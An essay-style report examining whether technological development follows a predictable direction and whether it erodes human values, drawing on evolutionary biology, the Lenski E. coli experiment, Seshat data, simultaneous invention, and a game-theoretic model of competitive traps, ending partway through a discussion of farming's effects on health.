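# Does technological development have a direction, and does it tend to harm human values?

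## What it means for change to have a direction and for that direction to be harmful

Philosophers, historians and economists have long asked whether civilisation develops in a definite direction, and evolutionary theory has since provided some methods for studying the question. Over the past ten thousand years, most of humanity has moved from foraging to farming and then to industry, and its tools have become far more powerful. One view is that competition between societies drove these changes and would drive similar ones if history started over. Another is that much of what changes, especially customs and values, does so almost at random. A third is that early accidents mattered most because they fixed what came later. Any of these views can be combined with the claim that the process tends to destroy what people value, perhaps permanently.

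Arguments about the direction of technological change often conflate three questions, even though answering one does not answer the others. The first is whether the change is directional, meaning that it would tend the same way if history ran again. The second is what drives it. The third is whether the result is bad by some standard that one can state.

The spread of farming shows why we should separate what caused a change from whether it would happen again and whether it was harmful. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* explains that farmers got more food out of a given piece of land than hunter-gatherers did, so their populations grew and they tended to win fights over territory. This explanation also gives some reason to expect farming to win if history were run again, since it doesn't depend on who farmed first. But early farmers were hungrier and sicker than foragers,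 and Assadi doubts that most people would have chosen the change. Someone who cares mainly about the cities and medicine that came much later could still welcome it.

Assadi's central term, "evolutionary future", means a future that competition drives in a direction almost no one would have chosen, though it might still turn out well. "Value erosion", a term from the political scientist Allan Dafoe, is harmful by definition, because it means the permanent loss of most of the future's potential value through competitive pressure. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) similarly prefers the neutral term "technological development" to "progress", because a growth in capability need not make things better, even if capability and improvement have gone together so far.

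It also matters which features of technological development have a direction, because the same capabilities could tend to emerge even if their dates were accidental. Bostrom allows that if history were re-run, the Industrial Revolution might happen at another time and place, or a slow trickle of invention might replace it, but he still expects most of the same basic capabilities to arrive eventually.

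### Four processes behind change

Selection is a change in which practices, values or agents are common, caused by some spreading or surviving better than others. Suppose half the cafés in a business district open at seven and half at nine. The early ones get the commuters' business, several of the late ones go bankrupt, and after ten years nearly every café opens at seven. This can happen without any owner changing his mind. Bostrom has imagined futures in which this kind of competition eliminates much of what makes life worth living.

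Drift is change caused by chance in copying and survival, not by any advantage. In an isolated village where children take their father's surname, a name dies out when the last man with it has no sons. After enough generations, everyone has one of a few surnames, though those names were never better than the others. The economist Robin Hanson fears that the values of modern societies now change in much the same way.

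Path dependence means that early events, possibly accidental ones, change which outcomes are likely later. For example, driving on the left is no better than driving on the right, but once most drivers in a country keep left, every new driver is better off keeping left too. A lock-in is a state that has become very unlikely to end.

Steering is change that happens because agents foresaw it and chose it. For example, Sweden drove on the left until 1967, when the government moved the whole country to the right on a single September morning. The old convention was therefore not a lock-in. If people choose a tool and it then causes a change they didn't foresee, they steered the adoption of the tool but not the later change.

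Knowing which of these processes caused a change isn't enough to tell whether the change is directional. Selection gives history a direction if the same traits win whatever the starting point, but sometimes which traits win depends on which are already common. Steering gives history a direction only if whoever ended up in charge would want roughly the same thing each time history was rerun.

All four can occur in one episode. Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) retells Pertti Pelto's study of the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in northern Finland who took up the snowmobile in the 1960s. A schoolteacher brought the first one to the district for his fishing trips. The herders saw what it could do and deliberately bought their own, which was steering. The snowmobiles let them finish the annual roundup in a single operation. But the herders no longer spent the winter close to their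 animals, and the tame reindeer went wild, after which only an organised fleet of snowmobiles could bring them in. Going back to skis had become much harder than staying on skis would have been, which is path dependence. Families who could not afford to buy and run the machines sold their stock and left herding, so the herders who remained were the motorised ones, which is selection.

Drift played the smallest part. Chance decided who brought the first snowmobile and when, but the machine then spread on its merits, and another visitor would presumably have brought one before long. If the herders had copied the teacher's make of snowmobile only because it was the one they had seen, their choice of make would have been drift in the full sense.

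### Why a trend does not prove a direction

Suppose a society tosses a fair coin every year and moves one step up for heads and one step down for tails. Neither direction is favoured, yet in a hundred tosses the longest run of heads or tails averages about seven. The typical distance from the start after *n* tosses is about √*n* steps, which is 10 steps after a hundred years and 100 after ten thousand. The walk also tends to stay on one side of its starting line for longer than most people expect. About half of all long walks never touch that line again after the halfway point, and about two in five spend at least nine-tenths of their time on one side. A chronicler with a thousand years of such a record would have an even chance of finding that society had stayed on the same side for the last five hundred, and would very likely propose a cause for it, even though every step was random.

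It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and miss a real but weak direction for a very long time. If the coin is biased 51 to 49, the average advance is 0.02 steps per toss. After a hundred tosses, that adds up to 2 steps, while the random scatter is about 10. The advance clearly exceeds the scatter only after some ten thousand tosses, when it is 200 steps and the scatter is 100.

A single history is a single walk, so examining its curve more closely will do little to reveal a bias, but observing more histories would help. A hundred societies, each observed for a hundred tosses, reveal the bias as well as one society observed for ten thousand, provided that they did not copy one another. Independent evidence about the mechanism could also reveal the bias, as inspecting the coin might.

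Some trends are less doubtful. Technical knowledge has mostly accumulated from one generation to the next, and Bostrom calls the overall pattern unmistakable. If the changes had been random, about as many techniques would have been lost as gained. But he cautions that a direction can be local. If history moved in cycles, an observer in an upswing would see centuries of steady growth even though history had no overall direction. Bostrom rejects a strictly cyclical history, arguing that the universe is too young to have repeated itself. That still leaves open the possibility that a particular political or moral trend is temporary and will reverse.

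### Harmful by what standard

"Human values" can mean what people care about now, or what they would endorse after reflecting with more knowledge. A third standard is the welfare of all sentient beings, including animals, whether or not people care about them. The assessment of the snowmobile differs under each standard.

The change looks good by the preferences the herders had when they bought the machines. They wanted a faster roundup and got one, and the households that kept up also got washing machines, telephones and chain saws. But other families lost their herds, so even this standard requires weighing some people's gains against others' losses.

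Reflection makes the case harder to judge. The Skolts' society of near equals became hierarchical almost overnight, and Winner stresses that nobody had chosen or intended this. If they had foreseen it, many might have refused to go ahead, while some might have decided that the telephone was worth it. We can't observe what they would have chosen, which is the standing weakness of the reflection standard.

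The mechanised roundups ran the reindeer hard, and the strain on pregnant females may be why fertility and numbers fell. If the animals' distress counts in its own right, it is a harm that the other two verdicts did not have to include. Whether the smaller herd was itself a loss depends on whether a herded reindeer's life is a good one, and on whether fewer good lives are worse than more.

The stakes can be much larger than in the reindeer case. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate that people slaughtered 68 billion animals for food in 2012. Many of these animals suffer in factory farms, plausibly so much that the total value of the present world is negative once we count them. Most shoppers plainly want cheap meat, so the industry can be a success by the first standard and a catastrophe by the last. Baum and colleagues also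 point out that this verdict could reverse if meat grown without animals replaced the farms.

People who judge change by its effect on welfare can still disagree about whether to look at the total, the average or the worst-off, and about how heavily to weigh suffering against happiness. On a theory that gives suffering enough weight, the growth of humanity could be bad.

Another problem with present preferences is that they change. In *Axiological Futurism*, John Danaher recalls that for a very long time most societies considered slaves and women morally inferior. A person who judged all later change by the values of such a society would have to count abolition as a harm. Danaher complains that studies of the future tend to expect enormous technological change but hardly any change in values, and he sees no guarantee that today's moral outlook is correct. This is a reason not to treat current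 preferences as a fixed standard, though it is a weaker objection to reflective endorsement. Reflective endorsement is also vulnerable, because Assadi notes that competition can change what agents want. Even if they later get a free choice about the future, competition will already have influenced it.

### The older debate about technological determinism

Technological determinism is, roughly, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society. *Does Technology Drive History?* (Smith, 1994) traces the modern debate to Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you a society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill one with the industrial capitalist. *Do Machines Make History?*, by the economist Robert Heilbroner (1967), separates the remark into two questions, whether technology evolves in a fixed sequence and whether a given technology imposes a given kind of society.

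Heilbroner cautiously answered yes to the first question and offered three pieces of evidence: different people often make the same discovery at about the same time, technology makes no sudden leaps, and experts can predict its general course. Simultaneous discovery is the best evidence of the three, because separate inventors are a little like separate runs of history, although inventors who read the same books are hardly independent. The absence of leaps proves little, since a random walk makes no leaps either. His main point about prediction was that many scientists would be willing to forecast capabilities fifty years ahead, but their willingness is weak evidence that the forecasts would be right. Heilbroner conceded that none of this amounted to proof.

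His two underlying reasons are stronger because they describe a mechanism. Nobody can build what no one yet understands, and people who do understand it still need industries that can make the parts. Hero of Alexandria had a steam toy in antiquity, but a useful steam engine needed large iron cylinders cast fairly accurately, and even Boulton and Watt struggled to make the piston fit.

Heilbroner made a weaker claim about technology's effect on society. Steam power required factory workers who kept strict hours and people to supervise them, but it did not require capitalism, since the Soviet Union used much the same machinery as the capitalist countries. He thought Marx would have been closer to the truth had he said that the steam-mill gives you the industrial manager rather than the industrial capitalist. He also limited the problem of technological determinism to a historical period in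 which markets and science had unleashed technical change but the means of controlling it were still rudimentary.

In *The Technological Society*, the French sociologist Jacques Ellul (1964) thought that no one could check or guide "technique", his term for machines and every standardised procedure for getting a result in the one best way. In his view, people had escaped hunger and cold only to fall under an artificial necessity just as harsh, and the means had grown so large that everyone had lost sight of the ends. Ellul therefore asserted a direction, a driver and a harm together. His argument is very hard to test because he classes engineers' proposals for controlling technique as more technique.

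Winner shared this worry but didn't treat the outcome as inevitable. He saw many currents of innovation moving towards uncertain destinations, and suggested calling the result "technological drift". He meant a mass of unintended consequences, not chance in copying, which is how this report defines drift above. He mainly distinguished between choosing a technology and adapting to it. Aristotle Onassis chose to build supertankers, and everyone else adapted to them, including people whose beaches were polluted with oil. Groups that might have objected tend to learn that they have a stake only after the damage is done. Winner also wrote that people sleepwalk through changes in the conditions of human life, which he called "technological somnambulism" and blamed partly on the belief in determinism.

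Later scholars attacked the whole idea. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe described how these "social constructivists" studied inventions close up and found arguments, dead ends and rival designs everywhere, so that even the shape of the bicycle was not inevitable. He thinks they were right about that but wrong to dismiss the large patterns. He observes that researchers who work at small scale tend to find choice, while those who work at large scale tend to find constraint. Both can be correct because small and large patterns can have different causes, as when wind causes the ripples on a harbour and the moon causes the tide.

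### The order of invention and the uses of inventions

Much of the disagreement eases if we separate the order in which inventions arrive from what people do with them. Heilbroner made this distinction himself, arguing that the general level of technology may follow its own sequence while its areas of application reflect the society around it. For example, France and then England developed interchangeable parts, but the system caught on in neither country. It succeeded in America, where the government backed it, labour was expensive and there were no guild traditions in the way. The essay *Technological inevitability* (2008) cites the ancient water mill and the Betamax video recorder as evidence against inevitability, since neither reached its full development. Both are good evidence against a fixed pattern of use, but not against the claim that a water mill has to come before a hydroelectric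 plant.

The order in which technologies appear is only partly fixed. Some inventions depend on earlier ones, and it is hard to imagine nuclear power before coal. Inventions that don't depend on each other could come in either order. Dafoe's example is the seatbelt, which could have been ready before the car. This leaves some room to steer the sequence, but Dafoe is cautious about how much, because steering requires finding two workable paths and foreseeing where each leads.

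Bostrom states the strong form of the claim about capabilities as the Technological Completion Conjecture: unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture might be false if some capability is too hard ever to reach. Even if it is true, we can't infer from it whether anyone will use a capability, or for what. Philo Farnsworth had little idea how television would affect society when he developed his tube.

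Most of the harm in question comes from how technologies are used. To show that history tends towards harm, one would therefore have to show both that inventions arrive in a fixed order and that something narrows their uses. Historians who opposed determinism liked to say that technology merely opens a door. Dafoe replies, in the 80,000 Hours interview, that military and economic competition forces people through it. Once one group gains an advantage from a new tool, the rest must adopt it or risk losing their resources to that group. If he is right, a society's freedom to leave a capability unused depends on how much military and economic pressure its rivals can exert.

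## Evidence on whether history would run the same way again

Nobody can rerun the history of civilisation, so the evidence on whether it would go the same way is indirect. The best of it comes from biology. Biologists can compare lineages that separated long ago but faced similar problems, and they can freeze microbes, thaw them years later and let them evolve again from that point.

### Contingency and convergence in the history of life

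In his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding and replaying the tape of life. He predicted that even a trivial change to an early event would send life down a pathway "radically different from the road actually taken", as quoted by the economist Matt Clancy in *Are Technologies Inevitable?* Gould's main evidence was the Burgess Shale, a bed of Canadian fossils about 508 million years old. Many of its animals had body plans unlike anything alive today, and Gould argued that no observer at the time could have picked out the few whose descendants would survive.

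Gould still had to explain why life has become more complex, which looks like a direction. *The Trajectory of Evolution and Its Implications for Humanity* (Stewart, 2019) sets out his explanation. Gould argued that life had to begin near the minimum possible complexity, which he called a "left wall", and that lineages changing at random could move away from the wall but not through it. Suppose many lineages start at the wall and move by coin toss, like the society in the earlier example, but turn back whenever they reach the wall. After 10,000 tosses, the average lineage is about 80 steps from the wall and a few are more than 300 steps away, even though the coin is fair.

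If selection had pushed every lineage towards greater complexity, the simplest forms should have become more complex or disappeared. Gould pointed out that bacteria have hardly grown more complex in billions of years and are still extremely successful. That is good evidence against a general push towards complexity, although selection could still favour it in particular lineages.

Stewart concedes that nobody has answered Gould on complexity, but he thinks selection has driven a different trend, towards cooperation on larger and larger scales. Simple cells combined into complex ones, complex cells into animals, and human bands into tribes, kingdoms and nation states. The usual objection is that cheats, who take the benefits of cooperation without contributing, will outcompete everyone else. Stewart's answer is "management", his term for anything with the power to reward contributors and suppress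 cheats, as a government does when it funds an army and punishes thieves.

Management explains how a large cooperative can hold together, but not how often one will arise. Life also began as small, separate units, so random change away from that lower limit would have produced some larger units anyway. The biological record is mixed. Multicellular organisms evolved from single cells at least two dozen times, whereas all known complex cells seem to share a single origin. Stewart himself does not expect selection alone to continue the trend. He thinks people would have to do so deliberately.

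Simon Conway Morris, a palaeontologist who worked on the Burgess Shale, drew the opposite conclusion from Gould's. He relies on convergence, in which separate lineages independently evolve similar features. The standard example is the camera-like eyes of vertebrates and octopuses. In *Evolution* he adds cases from the archaea and the eubacteria, two groups of microbes that split very early. Each group evolved its own rotary motor for swimming, and members of each adapted independently to extreme heat or extreme salt. He suggests that microbes on other planets may be more predictable than expected.

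A list of convergences doesn't show how often evolution repeats itself, though, because nobody knows how many useful solutions never evolved or evolved only once, as human language appears to have. Vertebrate and octopus eyes are also less independent than they look, because both groups inherited some of the same eye-building genes from a common ancestor. But Gould and Conway Morris disagree less than they seem to, because Gould was mostly asking which lineages would survive, while Conway Morris asks which abilities would appear. A replay without vertebrates could still produce some animal with a camera eye.

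### Replaying evolution with bacteria

The biologist Richard Lenski began a much more direct test in the late 1980s. He started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from the same strain and kept them in identical flasks with a little glucose. Every day the laboratory moves one per cent of each population into fresh liquid, which allows between six and seven generations of growth. It freezes a sample every 500 generations. *Microbial Experimental Evolution* reports a total of more than 68,000 generations, which would take humans about 1.7 million years, and says the populations were still adapting after 61,500.

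The twelve populations changed in many of the same ways. All of them came to grow much faster than their ancestor, developed larger cells, and lost the ability to feed on the sugar ribose.

The liquid also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. After about 15 years, or some 31,500 generations, one population evolved the ability to eat it. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reports that no other population had done so after 30 years.

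Citrate use might have needed one extremely rare mutation, which could have occurred in any population at any time, or it might have needed earlier mutations that happened to prepare this population for it. Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski tested these explanations by thawing samples from different points in the population's past and letting them evolve again. In three rounds of 72, 340 and 2,800 replays, citrate use evolved 4, 5 and 8 times. None of the 17 successes came from a sample taken before about generation 20,000. The team also screened 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor and found no citrate users. So the population's earlier history had made the change possible, or at least far more likely, but it was still rare.

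Leon and colleagues argue that the lineage also had to keep this potential until competition subsided. The change then altered living conditions for the other bacteria in the flask. Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015) report in *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype* that bacteria that could not eat citrate survived beside those that could for more than 10,000 generations, partly on carbon that the citrate users released, before dying out.

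A later experiment complicates the view, often repeated, that this result vindicates Gould. In 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich grew *E. coli* in conditions that strongly favoured any cell able to use citrate. The ability evolved dozens of times, sometimes within a few dozen generations. An innovation that is a historical accident under weak selection can therefore be close to routine under strong selection.

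Other laboratories have found that repeatability also depends on what researchers measure. *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* describes viruses whose history affected their genes but not their observable traits. In *Phenotypic and Genotypic Adaptation of Escherichia coli to Thermal Stress*, the genes that bacteria started with affected both their genetic changes and their traits as they adapted to heat. Traits are therefore sometimes more repeatable than the genetic changes behind them, but not always.

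### Separate beginnings of farming and the state

Human history has far fewer replays, and nobody controlled the conditions. The best ones come from people who had lost contact with each other before they took up farming. The villagers who domesticated maize in Mexico could not have learned farming from rice growers in China, and people also began farming separately in the Near East, New Guinea, the Andes and eastern North America. States arose with little or no outside model in perhaps six places, usually listed as Mesopotamia, Egypt, the Indus valley, China, Mesoamerica and the Andes.

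These repetitions are hard to dismiss as luck. But they all fall within the last 12,000 years or so, after our species had lived by foraging for more than 200,000. Such close timing suggests a common trigger, likely the warmer and steadier climate after the last ice age. The record supports the claim that humans in that climate tend to start farming somewhere. But many peoples never started farming on their own, and farming spread to much of the world because farmers outcompeted foragers.

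*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) emphasizes the meeting in 1519 between Hernán Cortés and the Aztecs, whose ancestors had been separated from his for over 10,000 years. Both societies had irrigated fields, street grids around a central plaza, money, tax officials, hereditary nobles and a monarch. The paper concludes that there is often only one efficient way to solve the problems societies face.

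In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago replies that the Aztecs had no carts. Mesoamericans put wheels on toys, and the Maya built wide, paved roads, yet people carried loads themselves. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable draught animals. Drago doubts this because people can push wheelbarrows, and because the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo on the animals' backs. He also mentions that large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never invented the state. These cases are strong evidence against the idea that every society finds the one best tool, but much weaker evidence against the idea that large, hierarchical societies will appear somewhere.

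Counting only the cases that fit can also exaggerate convergence. Matthijs Maas warns in *No True Scotland* that if we define a civilisation by its writing, roads and stone monuments, it becomes circular to claim that all civilisations converge on those things. That definition would exclude Cahokia, a city on the Mississippi that had a complex hierarchy but no writing. Preservation adds another bias. Stone pyramids survive and can be compared with each other, but the wooden towers Maas describes at Peshawar, 400 to 700 feet tall, burned down and left almost nothing.

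Industrialisation is much weaker evidence than farming because it started only once and then spread everywhere. Maas lists the proposed causes, which include accessible coal, a large population, the printing press, a culture of improvement and a long enough spell of peace. Many societies might have industrialised given the right geography if coal was the bottleneck, but perhaps very few would have if it was the culture. Historians can't easily tell which explanation is right from a single case.

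### Simultaneous invention

Individual inventions provide many more cases. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray brought nearly identical telephone designs to the patent office. Barnett and colleagues quote the sociologist Robert Merton, who held that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science and that the discoveries that need explaining are those made only once.

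The psychologist Dean Simonton studied how many people independently made each discovery. Kelly (2010) recounts in *Convergence* that the numbers followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern expected when many people each have a small chance of success. If an idea has one discoverer on average, there is about a 37 per cent chance that nobody finds it, the same chance that exactly one person does, and a 26 per cent chance that two or more do. With an average of three, the chance that nobody finds it falls to 5 per cent. Later generations can still find an idea that an earlier one missed, so chance can determine who makes a discovery and in which decade but has very little influence on whether anyone ever makes it.

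Simonton also found that more eminent scientists took part in more simultaneous discoveries. Lord Kelvin was involved in 30, so even a scientist as eminent as he was often replaceable.

But replacing the inventor is a much smaller change than replacing the society. The race between Bell and Gray is good evidence that the telephone did not depend on Bell. Because both men worked on improving the telegraph and drew on the same science, their race provides very little evidence about a world that had never built telegraphs.

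Clancy tries to imagine that larger change. New technologies mostly combine old ones, and a hundred components, for example, can form about 17 trillion different sets of ten. Inventors have tried almost none of the possible combinations, and early leads tend to grow. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* gives the example of the household refrigerator, which runs on electricity instead of gas because of the electric power industry's influence over consumers decades ago. But Clancy also argues that useful combinations may be rare, that people can find the same laws of nature by many routes, and that inventors, unlike mutations, can look ahead. He concludes that the timing, order and details could differ a great deal but that the major technologies would probably appear eventually. That seems about right, though it is his judgement rather than a measured result.

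### What ten thousand years of data contain

Seshat is a databank in which researchers record features of past societies in a common format. In 2018 Peter Turchin and colleagues used it to compare 414 societies from 30 regions over roughly 10,000 years. They combined 51 variables into nine measures, including population, territory, the size of the capital, levels of hierarchy, infrastructure, writing and money. The single dimension that captured the most variation in these measures accounted for about three-quarters of it. So a society with a large population usually also had many ranks of officials, good infrastructure and some form of record-keeping, whichever continent it was on.

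This is impressive, but it doesn't establish a direction, because a society can move back down the same dimension, as western Europe did after Rome fell. Some of the correlation is also unsurprising, since population, territory and the size of the capital are all measures of size. And many of the 30 regions traded with and conquered each other, so their histories aren't independent.

In 2022, Turchin and another group of colleagues looked for causes by asking which features of a society predicted that its complexity would later grow. They tested 17 candidates from the main theories, in more than 100,000 combinations. The best model combined productive agriculture with military technology, especially iron weapons and cavalry. Several theories about public goods and class conflict did worse.

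*Rise of the war machines* uses the same databank and traces military technology to the size of the world's population, the connections between regions, and enabling advances such as iron-working and horse riding. It finds that the size and sophistication of the individual state had no major role. So a ruler who wanted to stay out of this process had limited options, because most of the pressure came from beyond the border.

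The databank's weakness is missing information. In 2019 several Seshat researchers published a paper claiming that large societies came before belief in moralising gods. Bret Beheim and colleagues showed that in 61 per cent of the cases the researchers had treated missing records as proof that such beliefs were absent, and that the conclusion depended on this. The Seshat researchers retracted the paper in 2021. The studies of complexity instead estimate missing values, and physical evidence such as a city wall is easier to find than evidence of a belief about the gods. Still, the figures for poorly documented societies depend on expert guesses, so small differences between the 17 candidates are weak evidence.

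### A mechanism that could give technology a direction

If weapons and farming drove societies to become larger, there should be some process that connects them. Allan Dafoe has proposed one, which he calls military-economic adaptationism. It works roughly like this:

1. Societies differ in their tools and in how they organise work, taxes and war.
2. Some of these differences let a society produce more or fight better.
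3. A society with such an advantage can take its rivals' land, markets or allies.
4. The rivals copy the advantage, submit or disappear. Many copy it early because they can see what is coming.
5. What makes an army or an economy strong depends heavily on physics and geography, which would be the same in a rerun. Separate histories therefore get pushed in similar directions.

Under the Tokugawa shoguns, Japan was at peace and mostly closed to foreigners for over two centuries, and its gunnery fell behind Europe's without causing any trouble. After American warships arrived in 1853, it acquired a modern army, railways and heavy industry within a few decades. Its rulers chose these changes, but the alternative was foreign control.

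The same case shows that the mechanism works only when rivals are close enough to be a threat, the advantage is large enough to notice, and rivals can't agree not to use it. Assadi points out that it also fails when technology changes very fast, because the best institutions for one level of technology don't have time to spread before the next level arrives. Christopher Bertram had earlier proposed a similar theory in *International Competition in Historical Materialism*. His version allows for many exceptions, because more advanced technology only raises a society's chance of surviving.

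Dafoe treats military and economic competition as a special case of a wider theory in which something always selects among designs. If cyclists' tastes or a town's regulations determine which designs are selected, there is no reason for the results to be the same from town to town.

One reason for caution is that something can be widespread without having beaten its rivals. The political theorist Samuel Bagg thinks it quite likely that Darwinian ideas apply to culture in some form, but denies that this requires social scientists to change their practices substantially. Another reason is that competition can produce institutions that make history less predictable. *Contingency and History* (2022) identifies command-and-control institutions as an important source of contingency. In the 1430s, a Ming emperor's court ended China's great ocean voyages for the whole empire, whereas Columbus could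 try Spain after Portugal turned him down.

### How far the strong determinist claims hold up

Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture is hard to test because it sets no deadline for obtaining every important capability. A capability that nobody has developed yet is therefore not evidence against it, and neither is one that people lost and later recovered, such as Roman concrete. A permanent and successful ban on one line of research while the others continued would refute it. No ban in the historical record comes close to being permanent, but history is also short. Simultaneous invention makes the conjecture plausible for capabilities that many people can reach and want, but it provides little evidence about any that might take a thousand years of coordinated effort.

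Barnett and colleagues make a much stronger claim, that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and way, whatever anyone chooses now. They compare civilisation to a stream that runs down into a valley and that people can dam for a while but not stop. Their examples include Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery, which smugglers defeated, and American controls on strong encryption in the 1990s, which collapsed within five years. Barnett and colleagues founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, and their essay ends by inviting engineers to apply for jobs there. The conclusion that technology is inevitable suits their business, though this doesn't make the argument wrong.

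They acknowledge two cases that seem to count against their view. Many countries restricted nuclear power, but it had substitutes that worked about as well. Nobody has cloned a human, but they think cloning would take decades or centuries to bring benefits. This leaves a narrower claim, that attempts to forgo a technology will fail if it offers a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage.

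Drago objects that this is unfalsifiable, because anyone can look at a technology people did without and say its advantage wasn't decisive. He is right about how the essay uses the idea, though rating the advantage in advance could fix the problem. Nuclear weapons, the essay's best example, would be rated decisive by any such standard. But eighty years after the first test, only nine states have them. Several others could build them and have not, and South Africa built a few and then dismantled them. The example supports the claim that somebody will build a decisive weapon, but not that everyone who can will do so.

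The claim about order is the weakest. Governments subsidised wind and solar power long before they could compete with coal, and Drago argues that the subsidies are why they are competitive now. Barnett and colleagues could reply that solar power would have become cheap eventually. That might be true, but the order and timing would still have been open, and they can matter a great deal if the technology that prevents the damage comes late. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed, restrained or abandoned a technology. Many still need proper study, so they are better evidence that the question is open than that restraint works.

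The essay applies its argument mainly to AI. It predicts that machines that replace workers will outcompete machines that assist them, because a robot that can clean a room alone doesn't need a person in every room. This is a prediction about which machines people will use, so it depends on competition staying strong and on buyers not preferring something else. The essay also argues that full automation would be good, chiefly because it would bring abundance and medical advances. That claim needs separate support, because an inevitable outcome could still be terrible.

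### Capabilities recur more reliably than values

Nearly all of this evidence is about what societies could do and how large they grew. The nine Seshat measures do not include how a society treated its slaves, women or animals. Spain and the Aztec Empire both had tax collectors when Cortés arrived, but they worshipped different gods, and the Spaniards were horrified by human sacrifice while their own Inquisition had heretics burned. Assadi observes that some constitutions and many features of the world religions have lasted a very long time without obviously being the most competitive options.

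However, some morally important things did recur. Early states on different continents repeatedly produced kings, hereditary nobles and forced labour, and Maas notes that many of these states reduced most of their subjects' freedom, height and lifespan. If competition reliably favours large states at that level of technology, it may also favour a good deal of oppression.

It is much harder to tell whether later moral changes would recur. Twentieth-century industrial powers ran similar factories under democracies, military dictatorships and communist parties. Societies were already trading with, copying and coercing each other when legal slavery disappeared, so its abolition is close to a single case, and we have no second, isolated industrial civilisation to compare it with.

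## Competition that leads where nobody chose to go

If competition favoured large, oppressive states in early history, it did so whether or not their subjects wanted them. Game theory explains how competition can produce a bad result even when everyone involved can foresee it.

### A trap for ten societies

Suppose each of ten societies can adopt some practice, such as keeping a larger army or burning a dirtier fuel. A society that adopts it gains 3. But every adoption also costs each of the ten societies 1, including the adopter. Adopting therefore leaves a society 2 better off than refraining, however many others have adopted:

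| Other societies that adopt | Score if it adopts | Score if it refrains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | −3 |
| 9 | −7 | −9 |

So all ten adopt, and each ends with 3 − 10 = −7, whereas each would have had 0 if none had adopted. This is a many-player version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects each do better by informing on the other, but both do worse if both inform than if neither does. It is a competitive trap, in which each party gains by taking a step that leaves everyone worse off if all take it.

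The early adopters do well for a while. With two adopters, each has a score of 1. The third adoption brings all three back to 0, and the fourth leaves every society worse off than at the start. A society that judged the practice by the early adopters' results would be badly misled.

The result depends on several assumptions. An adopter gets the whole benefit but bears only a tenth of the harm. No society can shield itself from harm that others cause, and each cares only about its own score. The societies decide separately and only once, and they cannot make binding agreements.

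The result can change if the societies face the same decision every year. Each might refrain as long as everyone refrained the year before, but adopt for good after any breach. A society that broke this agreement would gain 2 in the first year and then lose 7 every year. If it values each year at a fraction *d* of the year before, the later losses are worth 7*d*/(1 − *d*). This is more than 2 whenever *d* is above 2/9, so any society that values next year at more than about 22 per cent of this year should keep the agreement. But repetition doesn't guarantee restraint, because if each society expects the others to adopt, adopting is still its best response. The threat of permanent adoption also fails if nobody can detect a breach, or if the first adopter becomes strong enough to ignore the others.

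Enforcement works more directly. A fine of more than 2 removes the incentive to adopt. If inspectors catch only half of the breaches, the fine must be more than 4. The societies would still have to pay for the inspectors, and each would prefer to leave that to the others.

An agreement doesn't have to include everyone to be worthwhile. If four societies refrain while six adopt, the four end at −6, which is better than −7. The six end at −3, though. The four can tolerate richer neighbours if the scores measure comfort, but if the scores measure military strength, the six may conquer them.

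Selection can also spread a practice so slowly that few people living through the change would notice it. If societies with the practice grow 2 per cent faster per generation than those without it, their share of the population rises from a tenth to nine-tenths in about 220 generations, or roughly 5,500 years.

### How farming spread

Farming is the main historical case of this kind. It did not obviously benefit the people who first tried it. In 2011 the economist Samuel Bowles estimated the calories early cereal farmers and foragers got per hour of work and found no sign that the farmers did better. Their advantage was that they got more food from each hectare and could store it. Settled mothers didn't have to carry infants between camps and could wean them on porridge, so births probably came closer together. In many regions, the share of children and adolescents among cemetery skeletons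 rose after farming arrived, as one would expect if the birth rate had risen.

The population then grew and ate the extra food. Suppose a valley supports 100 foragers and farming it yields ten times as much food. The farmers eat well until there are about 1,000 of them. They are then as hungry as the foragers were, but they outnumber the foragers in the next valley by ten to one. According to Assadi, those foragers can move away, die or take up farming themselves. The farmers can't easily go back either, because hunting and gathering in their valley would not feed 1,000 people.

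Archaeologists long argued over whether farming spread because farmers moved or because their neighbours copied them. Ancient DNA indicates that both happened. The first farmers of central Europe descended mainly from people who had come from Anatolia, with only a little ancestry from local foragers, although that share later rose. In Anatolia and elsewhere in the Near East, early farmers descended largely from local foragers, who must have taken up farming themselves. Displacement therefore explains well how farming crossed much of Europe, but not how it began.

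The evidence that farming made people less healthy comes mostly from bones and teeth. In 1984 Mark Cohen and George Armelagos published a collection of skeletal studies from around the world, most of which found that health declined after people began to farm. At Dickson Mounds in Illinois, where people came to depend on maize, defects in tooth enamel, which childhood hunger or illness can cause, became nearly 50 per cent more common. Signs of anaemia became about four times as common. Jared Diamond made these findings famous in an essay that called farming the worst mistake in human history. Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, since nobody chose this path for humanity.

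In 1992 James Wood and colleagues questioned whether damaged skeletons show poor health. A lesion takes time to form, so a skeleton with lesions may belong to someone who survived an illness for years, while a frailer person died of it at once and left unmarked bones. Average age at death can also mislead, because a growing population has more children and therefore more child deaths, even if each person's chances of survival are unchanged.

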